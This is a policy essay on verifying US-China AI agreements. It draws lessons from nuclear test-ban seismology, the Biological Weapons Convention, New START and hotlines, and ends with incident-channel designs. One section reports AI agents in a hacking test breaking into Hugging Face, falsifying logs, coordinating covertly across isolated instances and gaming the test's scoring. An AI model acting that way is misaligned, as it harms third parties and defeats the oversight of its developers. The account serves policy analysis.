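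An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth. American analysts measured the waves at many stations, averaged the results into a magnitude, and converted the magnitude into a yield with a formula based on past explosions. The government's formula was secret, but the Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes published one for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives it as approximately:

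magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log10(yield in kilotons)

Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of only 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. If the Soviets set off exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, 95% of estimates would therefore fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and a little over half between 118 and 190. Half would be above the limit, so a country that carried out 20 such tests would appear to have broken the treaty about ten times. If the errors were independent, there would also be a 40% chance that at least one test was estimated at 300 kilotons or more.

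These errors would also make cheating risky. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, calculates that a single 300-kiloton test had one chance in 40 of appearing legal, and that two such tests had one chance in 1,600 of both appearing legal. A Pentagon witness nevertheless told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300, as if the Soviets could exploit the whole margin. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a cheat can't choose the direction of the error. Their argument is good for large violations but weaker for small ones. With the same margin of error, a 170-kiloton test would look illegal about 64% of the time, not much more often than a legal test at the limit.

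Combining several kinds of seismic wave reduces the random error. If n independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of K, together they are accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√n). When K is 2, two methods together are accurate to within a factor of 1.6, and three to within 1.5. The government had not formally adopted such combinations, so it kept telling policymakers that the uncertainty was a factor of two.

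### The dispute over geology

Combining methods doesn't remove an error that pushes every estimate in the same direction. The Americans had based their formula mostly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock under the Kazakh site is older and colder and absorbs less, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same size. American scientists had known about this problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

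Sykes estimated a difference of about 0.35 magnitude units between Nevada and the part of the Kazakh site he used as his reference. The table uses his figures to show how much too high an estimate would be without a correction for geology.

| Actual yield (kilotons) | Estimate with no correction | Estimate with half the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 140 | 83 |
| 90 | 250 | 150 |
| 150 | 420 | 250 |

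When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting. But its members wanted to be sure they caught any violation, so they recommended only about half the correction the evidence supported. On the figures above, any Soviet test over about 90 kilotons would tend to look illegal after that correction.

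Even this partial correction made some people suspicious. A newspaper column from about 1982, *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats on Test Ban*, claimed that American scientists had secretly doubled the size of the tests they would accept, that the Soviets had then doubled their explosions, and that intelligence experts suspected a leak to the Kremlin. Sykes's later estimates do show that the Soviets tested nothing above 120 kilotons at the Kazakh site from mid-1973 until June 1979. But Moscow wouldn't have needed a leak to learn that the Americans were overestimating its tests, because the Americans had already complained about them.

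During the 1980s, the U.S. executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the limit. When the analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it, and both results were consistent with compliance.

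The main critics of the accusations were not independent of each other. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study, Sykes had sat on its advisory panel, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported a complete test ban. Testimony from Livermore is better evidence because the laboratory designed nuclear weapons and had little reason to want a ban. One of its scientists told the Senate in 1987 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

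### The 1988 experiment

As a partial remedy, the treaty required each government to give the other the yields of two past tests in each testing area, along with geological data, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But this exchange would begin only after ratification, and some senators wouldn't ratify the treaty because they thought the estimates were too inaccurate. The exchange took place in June 1988, 12 years after the limit took effect. An earlier exchange might not have settled the argument, because the Americans had no independent way to check the yields the Soviets declared.

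American politics also delayed ratification. Carter set the treaty aside because he wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Reagan and Bush opposed a complete ban, and van der Vink and Paine argue that their administrations used verification as an excuse to avoid one. They quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some of his former colleagues welcomed the limitations of the administration's preferred monitoring method because arguing about it used up time.

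In this method, called CORRTEX, technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. The administration claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3. That accuracy depended on placing the cable carefully, since an error of one metre could shift an estimate near 150 kilotons by 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also required foreign technicians at the test site and could not measure secret tests. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic stations could do about as well once the Soviet site had been calibrated.

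In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests on site. Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification* estimates the yield of the Soviet test from distant seismic records. Neither government published the on-site results, so the figures for them come from press reports.

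| Test | On-site estimate (kilotons) | Distant seismic estimate (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| American, in Nevada | 155–163 | 140, by the Soviets |
| Soviet, in Kazakhstan | 115 and 122 | 113, by Sykes and Ekstrom |

Washington's preferred method therefore made an American test look illegal, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported the result. The State Department replied that the test had complied with the treaty, and it probably had, since the reading was within the method's margin of error. By the same reasoning, a Soviet reading slightly above 150 was not evidence of cheating either.

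Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules on 1 June 1990. The rules let each country take its own measurements of the other's tests above 50 kilotons and inspect the site for those above 35. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on 11 December, according to FAS. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test on 24 October, so the Americans never used the new rules to measure one.

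American assessments did become more accurate. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that it could rule out any major Soviet violation since 1976 (Boren, 1990, *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance*). To disguise a 300-kiloton test, the Soviets would have had to spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars digging a huge cavity to muffle it. The committee couldn't rule out a few slight violations, though it doubted they would have had much military value. Sykes found five tests with estimated yields of 157 to 170 kilotons, all within the margin of error, and thought nobody could reliably detect an excess of 10% or less.

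The committee also thought that uncertainty about Soviet compliance had justified negotiating stricter rules. But it warned that the rules might let Soviet inspectors spy on American weapons programmes, and that the government had not finished assessing this danger.

If the United States and China agree on a compute threshold, they should calibrate their estimates of training compute as soon as they sign. Each could carry out a training run of known size while the other measured the data centre's power use and inspected its chips. They could also lower the threshold in stages, as the Office of Technology Assessment proposed for nuclear tests. It suggested starting with a limit of 10 kilotons, which existing methods could check, while building a network designed for tests as small as 1 or 2 kilotons. The two governments would lower the limit as they gained confidence. More efficient algorithms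 will force any compute threshold down, so monitoring equipment should also be designed for a lower threshold than the one in force.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It had no inspectors or other system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

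In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. From 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention were supposed to exchange information each year about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the Soviet declarations left out the weapons programme.

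Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. But Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to these experts, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s.

The visits also corrected a Soviet mistake. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme too, until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found none. Nixon had publicly ended the American programme in 1969, but Alibek hadn't believed the announcement. If the United States and China exchanged declarations about AI that neither could check, one government might likewise disbelieve the other's honest declaration.

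### New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The two governments exchanged detailed data every six months and notified each other when missiles moved or changed status. Each could conduct up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it without seeing how they were designed. By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

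This system gave each government a much better idea of how many warheads the other's missiles carried. Without it, a cautious planner would have to assume that every missile carried as many as it could. In the last full exchange of data, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit.

Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation of the treaty for refusing inspections and meetings. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month but promised to keep to the treaty's limits. The United States withheld its own data in response. American estimates became less certain, and the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. The treaty expired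 on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

New START's checks worked well for nine years, but the breakdown in relations over Ukraine ended them. Transparency between the United States and China could end just as suddenly in a crisis over Taiwan. Some of the information they had already shared would remain useful for a while, since a large data centre is hard to move, but its owner could fill it with newer chips within months.

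### The 2015 cyber accord

In September 2015, President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. They also promised to answer requests for help with investigations and to set up regular talks. The governments exchanged no information about their own hacking operations, so each had to detect violations itself, with help from private security companies and victims.

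The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that it was finding fewer than ten intrusions a month by China-based groups, down from about 60 in early 2013. Much of the fall came before the accord. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, the US government was threatening sanctions, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. Some groups may also have become harder to detect, so detected intrusions may have fallen faster than actual ones.

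American officials later accused China of resuming the thefts. In November 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said China had gone well beyond the accord's limits, and the next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign. Beijing denied the accusations. The accord did little to make either side's assessments more accurate. Compliance was also open to dispute, because the accord still allowed spying for national security and an outsider often can't tell why someone stole a file. The dispute over distillation could run into the same difficulty, since a Chinese company can collect answers from an American model without Beijing knowing.

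### Hotlines and missile notices

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but neither government is obliged to answer. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

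Neither refusal broke a formal promise, but each left the other side guessing about China's intentions when it most wanted to know them. Chinese officials may not feel free to speak before their leaders have decided what to say. Beijing has also used contact as leverage. It cut off several military channels in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and restored them only after Xi and President Biden met in November 2023.

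Advance notice has worked better, at least once. On 25 September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test there in 44 years. It told Washington beforehand, and the Pentagon called this a step in the right direction. American radar operators could compare the launch with the notice and had less reason to mistake it for an attack. But China had no standing obligation to notify the United States and could choose not to next time.

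A planned notice is easier to give than an answer during a crisis, because officials can prepare it in advance and nobody has to admit a mistake. The Chinese or American government might therefore be more willing to announce a large training run than to take a call about an AI agent that had just attacked a foreign network.

### Rivals sign what they already mean to do

A record of compliance can make agreements look more effective than they are. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states usually keep treaties because they sign ones that require little change in their behaviour. A more demanding treaty would give states more reason to cheat, so it would need stronger punishments to survive.

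The Threshold Test Ban Treaty partly fits their argument, since both countries finished their large tests before the limit took effect. But it did restrain them somewhat. Soviet tests in Kazakhstan clustered around 138 kilotons, and American tests also clustered just under the limit, partly because designers were testing larger weapons at reduced power. In an earlier article, *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, Sykes argued that compliance had held back the development of Soviet warheads. So the two rivals complied with a limit that restricted them, though their compliance doesn't show that they would have kept to a limit of 10 kilotons.

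The other agreements have the same problem. The United States had already given up biological weapons when it signed the convention banning them, while the Soviet Union could sign because nobody would check. Chinese hacking was already falling when Xi made his promise in 2015. Years of compliance with a compute cap that neither country expected to reach would be just as hard to interpret.

Successful cheating can also distort the record. Until Pasechnik defected, someone counting treaty violations might have listed Soviet compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention as disputed. Other violations may never have come to light. Someone who relied on official American reports in 1987 would have made the opposite error with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, counting violations that probably never happened.

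### Where AI is different

Other governments knew when the Soviets had tested a large nuclear weapon, because a 150-kiloton explosion registered on seismometers around the world. The United States and the Soviet Union argued only about the explosion's size. An AI training run produces no such signal, so a foreign government might not know that one had taken place.

AI also has nothing quite like a missile for inspectors to count. They can count chips, but not copies of a model. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes AI as a general-purpose technology, more like the internal combustion engine than a missile. It warns that as military power comes to depend more on software, governments may find it harder to judge each other's strength. It also notes that AI could instead make rivals easier to assess by helping intelligence agencies analyse what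 they collect.

The nuclear treaties covered weapons that governments owned, so Soviet leaders could learn the yield of a Soviet test from their own officials. An American president has to learn about a training run from a private company.

But private organisations can sometimes move faster than governments. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The next year, the White House rejected a congressional proposal for a similar network run by the US government. American and Chinese researchers could likewise test ways to measure training runs at a university data centre before their governments agree to use them.

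AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. Between 1976 and 1990, more accurate missiles reduced the need for very large warheads, and designers got better at predicting a weapon's full yield from a smaller test. These changes made the 150-kiloton limit somewhat less important, but it still restricted something both militaries cared about. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, the largest training run would use about a thousand times as much compute after five years. If the United States and China took 14 years to settle a dispute about one training run, the model would be obsolete long before they finished.

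## What have Washington and Beijing agreed, and what would make an incident channel work?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit training, and no public account of their meetings mentions a compute threshold, though officials may have raised one in private. The incident channel is the closest thing they have to a shared reporting rule. By early December 2026, neither government had said publicly which incidents it would report, who would report them or how soon.

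### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

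In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither leader made his affirmation conditional on the other's agreement. Each already thought human control was sensible, so diplomats only had to negotiate when and where to announce it.

The official AI talks then lapsed for two years. They revived after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and would not be released publicly. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep such models away from non-state actors. A Chinese spokesperson confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue".

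The leaders went further in Washington in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both and said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

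Two days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue's next session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two leaders discussed AI themselves, but the published accounts of their meeting don't describe a separate session of experts. They planned to meet again at December's G20 summit in Miami.

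### Two accounts of each agreement

The two governments have described each of this year's agreements differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
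| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in major military decisions | More communication on safety risks, and AI under human control |

The difference in names could affect which incidents the channel covers. EconoTimes reports that the White House used the term "super intelligence" for the emerging technologies the arrangement covers. If an older and simpler program shut down a port, Beijing might call it an AI incident while Washington decided the channel didn't apply.

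The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Trump said that he and Xi wanted guardrails, and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the two men agreed guardrails were good. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an NBC interview in which Trump added that they "didn't get into the definition". The phrase is therefore Trump's description of a conversation, and nobody has said what the guardrails are.

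The phrase does not appear in the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes this as a pledge by both sides, but Xinhua's English text attributes it to Xi alone.

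Bessent's claim about military decisions goes beyond anything in the readout. According to The Straits Times, he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version covers far more decisions. Because both require only involvement, an officer could satisfy either by approving a machine's recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. The 2024 statement was narrower but clearer, because it named one decision and both governments published it.

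The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day was an obvious place to record the new understanding. In one of its four points, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war must never be fought and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they don't mention AI, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The White House had not published its own readout that day, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026).

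Leaders often agree on something loosely and describe it to suit their audiences at home, so these gaps don't show that either government is lying. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) calls the result of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity". Vague wording helps leaders leave a summit on good terms, but it gives little guidance to an official who has to decide whether to send a warning.

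### How a warning would travel

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese computer network. Before Beijing can receive a useful warning, the company has to notice what happened and tell the US government. Officials then have to decide that the incident is serious enough to report and contact someone in Beijing who can act on it.

**Detection.** American companies monitor their own agents, with mixed results. In September six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum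 standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The companies also agreed to publish a plan for technical controls that stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. Such controls could catch a runaway agent sooner. But neither report of the statement mentions a duty to tell the government if an agent escapes, and the accord does not bind any Chinese company.

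Open-weight models, which most leading Chinese developers release, are harder to monitor. Once someone has downloaded a model and changed it, the developer has no logs of what it does. A criminal in a third country could use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital without anyone in China knowing.

No US federal law requires AI developers to report such incidents. The main reporting duties come from two US states, the European Union and China.

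| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | About 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Provider of a model with systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
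| China's cybersecurity incident rules, since November 2025 | Operator of the affected network | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

The European deadlines come from a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. The Act itself requires reports "without undue delay". The Chinese deadlines are the shortest, but they apply to whoever runs the damaged network. A Chinese company whose agent damaged someone else's network abroad might not have to report it to Beijing under these rules.

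The American rules have a different gap because they depend on a compute threshold. If an efficient model trained with 10^25 FLOP broke into a power company, its developer wouldn't owe California a report. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the federal government but doesn't have to. The European Commission could therefore have a stronger legal right than the White House to be told about an American AI accident.

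**Judging the incident.** The two governments have not published what kind of incident would trigger a warning. Washington has some ability to assess technical dangers quickly. At the 3 December meeting, officials repeated their assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. But Washington would also have to decide whether to tell a rival about a danger, and lawyers for the company involved, the intelligence agencies and the White House could all want a say in that decision.

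Bessent has said that either government will be able to notify the other swiftly. Officials haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what the recipient should do with a warning, according to EconoTimes. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Calls could also go unanswered, as they have on military hotlines between the two countries.

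### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for download. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. In an investigation published on 26 August, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored.

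OpenAI's technical report and press coverage give these dates:

- 11–13 July: the agents attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them.
- 26 August: OpenAI, METR and the research organisation Redwood publish their reports.

Detection was the slowest step. The victim disclosed the intrusion four days before the company responsible identified its own agents, and by then the attack had been over for a week.

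It isn't clear whether California's law required a report. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident". One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not the deception of OpenAI, so it is arguable whether the exclusion applies. If the law did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have required a report by 23 July, and the European code by 25 July if it covered the model.

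Whether Washington should then have told Beijing depends on the trigger. Experts have proposed several.

| Proposed trigger | Would the intrusion have met it? |
|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country (Paul Triolo) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown (Kyle Chan of Brookings) | Probably not |
| Serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if the losses were large enough or Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure |

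The third trigger comes from *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy brief. This trigger could miss an attack by 700 coordinated agents yet require a notice about a robotaxi crash that seriously injured two passengers. Harm is easy to measure, but the attack was alarming because of what the agents did without permission. A good trigger would cover both serious harm and any agent that escapes its developer's control and enters someone else's system.

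### If the target had been Chinese

Suppose the agents had attacked a Chinese site that hosts models, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders, false logs and perhaps a trail leading to American servers, which would have looked like an intelligence agency's operation against China's AI industry. Relations over AI were already poor that summer. Bessent had floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and a Chinese government database had listed an alleged back door in Anthropic's Claude, as Xiao recounts. Beijing could have retaliated for an attack that no American official had ordered.

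Washington could have sent a notice on 20 or 21 July, as soon as OpenAI told it. The notice could have said that:

- an American company's agents had probably entered the site between 11 and 13 July, during a test;
- no government agency had ordered or known about the intrusion;
- the company was containing the agents;
- the agents had used certain network addresses and accounts, which the site should block;
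- a named engineer would answer questions, and a fuller account would follow.

An early notice would have been incomplete, because OpenAI knew only that its agents were likely responsible, and METR's figures for the number involved came five weeks later. Officials don't like to send a rival information they may have to correct, so the channel should explicitly allow early notices marked as unconfirmed.

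Beijing would still have spent at least a week without an explanation, because no American official had one to give. Washington could have found out sooner if Beijing had used the channel to ask. Chinese officials could have sent the times of the attack and the addresses it came from, and American officials could have asked the few companies capable of running so many agents to check their records. That might have cut the wait to a day or two. Neither government has said whether the new channel will allow questions as well as announcements.

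Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the notice. A government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident, so the denial alone would prove little. Chinese investigators could check the addresses and accounts against their own records. A match would show that the sender knew how the attack happened, but not that it was an accident.

Beijing would also learn something from the timing of Washington's message. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 40% chance that Washington ordered the attack. If it did, there is a 5% chance that it would warn Beijing before Beijing complained and a 60% chance that it would explain itself only afterwards. Otherwise it would stay silent. If the attack was an accident, those chances are 50% and 40% if American companies detect such accidents quickly, and 10% and 80% if they are slow. These invented numbers give the following results.

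| What Washington does | Chance that it ordered the attack, if companies detect quickly | If companies detect slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Warns Beijing before any complaint | 6% | 25% |
| Explains only after a complaint | 50% | 33% |
| Stays silent | 70% | 70% |

An early warning is convincing because an attacker would rarely want to give one. It is much less convincing when companies detect incidents slowly, because few genuine accidents then lead to early warnings. Better monitoring inside American companies would therefore make American warnings more believable in Beijing. But a late explanation raises suspicion when Beijing knows that the companies usually detect incidents quickly.

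The case also shows that technical help can cross the border. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the intrusion. If so, an American victim benefited from a Chinese product that it could download without any government arranging access.

### Three designs

The incident-reporting brief proposes a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system. Each government would report within 48 hours through existing secure contacts. Each report would briefly describe the model, the failure, the damage, whether the danger was contained and what would happen next. A joint working group of developers from both countries would review the reports.

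This is the most complete of the published designs, and its list of contents would have suited the Hugging Face case, but its deadline would have been too early. The brief counts 48 hours from the incident, so the notice would have been due on 15 July, five days before OpenAI identified its agents. The 48 hours should start when a government learns that a model from its country was probably involved. The working group is also a weak point, because Chinese and American developers compete and would report less if their rivals were going to read the reports. The group could instead review cases some months later, with the sensitive details removed.

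Triolo told VOA that each government would probably need technical staff dedicated to the incident channel, either in its existing AI safety institution or in a new regulator. Such staff would address what Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand frontier models but only governments can manage a national crisis. An ordinary duty officer might not know whether "the agent has left its sandbox" describes a nuisance or an emergency. Dedicated staff would cost little, but they would be idle much of the time unless the governments gave them other work.

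MacCarthy and Schonander suggest work of this kind, with experts from both governments meeting often to share methods for testing models and reducing risks, without negotiating concessions. Export controls and China's use of open models would stay off the agenda. In July, they thought even Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed "red lines" was more than anyone could reasonably expect. The leaders announced a channel two months later, so they were too cautious about that, although the announcement contained no red lines.

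Their proposal would not get a warning to Beijing by itself, though they suggest that the experts might contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. Regular meetings would make a warning easier to understand, because experts who had compared notes for a year would know each other's terms. They could also rehearse the channel with an imaginary incident. Both sides would need to send the right people, since the Geneva talks went wrong partly because the delegations didn't match. The experts would also need to be able to travel without fearing trouble at home or at the border, which Xiao says researchers increasingly worry about.

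The three designs complement one another. The brief sets out what a notice would contain, Triolo proposes the staff to send it, and MacCarthy and Schonander propose meetings that would help the other side understand it. The governments could start by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, a smaller step that Xiao recommends. That requires no new institution or law, and the list could be ready within weeks.

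Some incidents would need a faster route than any of these. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if AI affected nuclear command systems, word should quickly reach both leaders. The technical contacts would therefore need a way to send warnings directly to the military crisis line that the two countries plan to strengthen.

### What a report gives away

A report can expose weaknesses in both the system that failed and the one it attacked. An American notice about Hugging Face might have revealed to Chinese intelligence what OpenAI's agents could do and how they got in, before other companies had fixed the same flaw. Companies also worry about losing business. After the Chinese database reported the alleged back door in Claude, Alibaba banned its staff from using the product.

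A first notice can leave out the method of attack and list only the addresses to block and the passwords to change. If the victim needed to know the method to fix the flaw, the company could explain it directly. In this case, telling Beijing would also have added little risk, because OpenAI and METR published detailed accounts within six weeks.

The objection is stronger for secret work. If an agent escaped from a classified American project, a notice to Beijing could reveal that the project existed. Washington would probably stay silent unless the agent had already done serious damage in China. Beijing would do the same, so the channel will work best for accidents at commercial companies. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well both governments protect sensitive information.

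### False reports and empty talk

A government could use the channel to deceive, by attacking a rival's network and then reporting an accident or blaming an uninvolved company. Even honest questions would reveal information. If Beijing asked about the intrusions it had detected, a hostile Washington could work out which ones Beijing had missed.

A government can already falsely deny an attack through its embassy or a press conference, but a familiar and usually honest channel could make the lie more persuasive. A notice should therefore never oblige the recipient to accept the explanation or stop its own investigation. Repeated use would also make a false explanation less believable. Beijing could easily believe that one attack on Chinese chipmakers was an accident, but not a third within a year, particularly if Washington refused to let anyone question the company involved.

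Other critics fear that leaders will present a hotline as a safety policy and go on building more dangerous models. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development, VOA reports. Chris McGuire wanted the new dialogue to place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. An incident channel would neither pause development nor constrain it. Beijing would have learned of the Hugging Face intrusion through such a channel only after the agents had finished.

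There is no sign that Trump and Xi were close to agreeing on a compute cap, and Trump opposes international regulation of AI. Refusing to set up the incident channel would therefore not have produced a cap. If they had been close to agreeing on one, the channel might have been a poor substitute.

Talks could still take the place of limits later if officials cite the channel to oppose new laws. That is less likely if the channel leads to the domestic reporting duties that Triolo considers necessary: a federal rule in the United States, and a Chinese rule that covers developers as well as network operators. Those rules would be useful even if the two governments stopped talking. If neither rule exists a year from now and the contacts have not exchanged even a test message, the critics will have been right about the channel.
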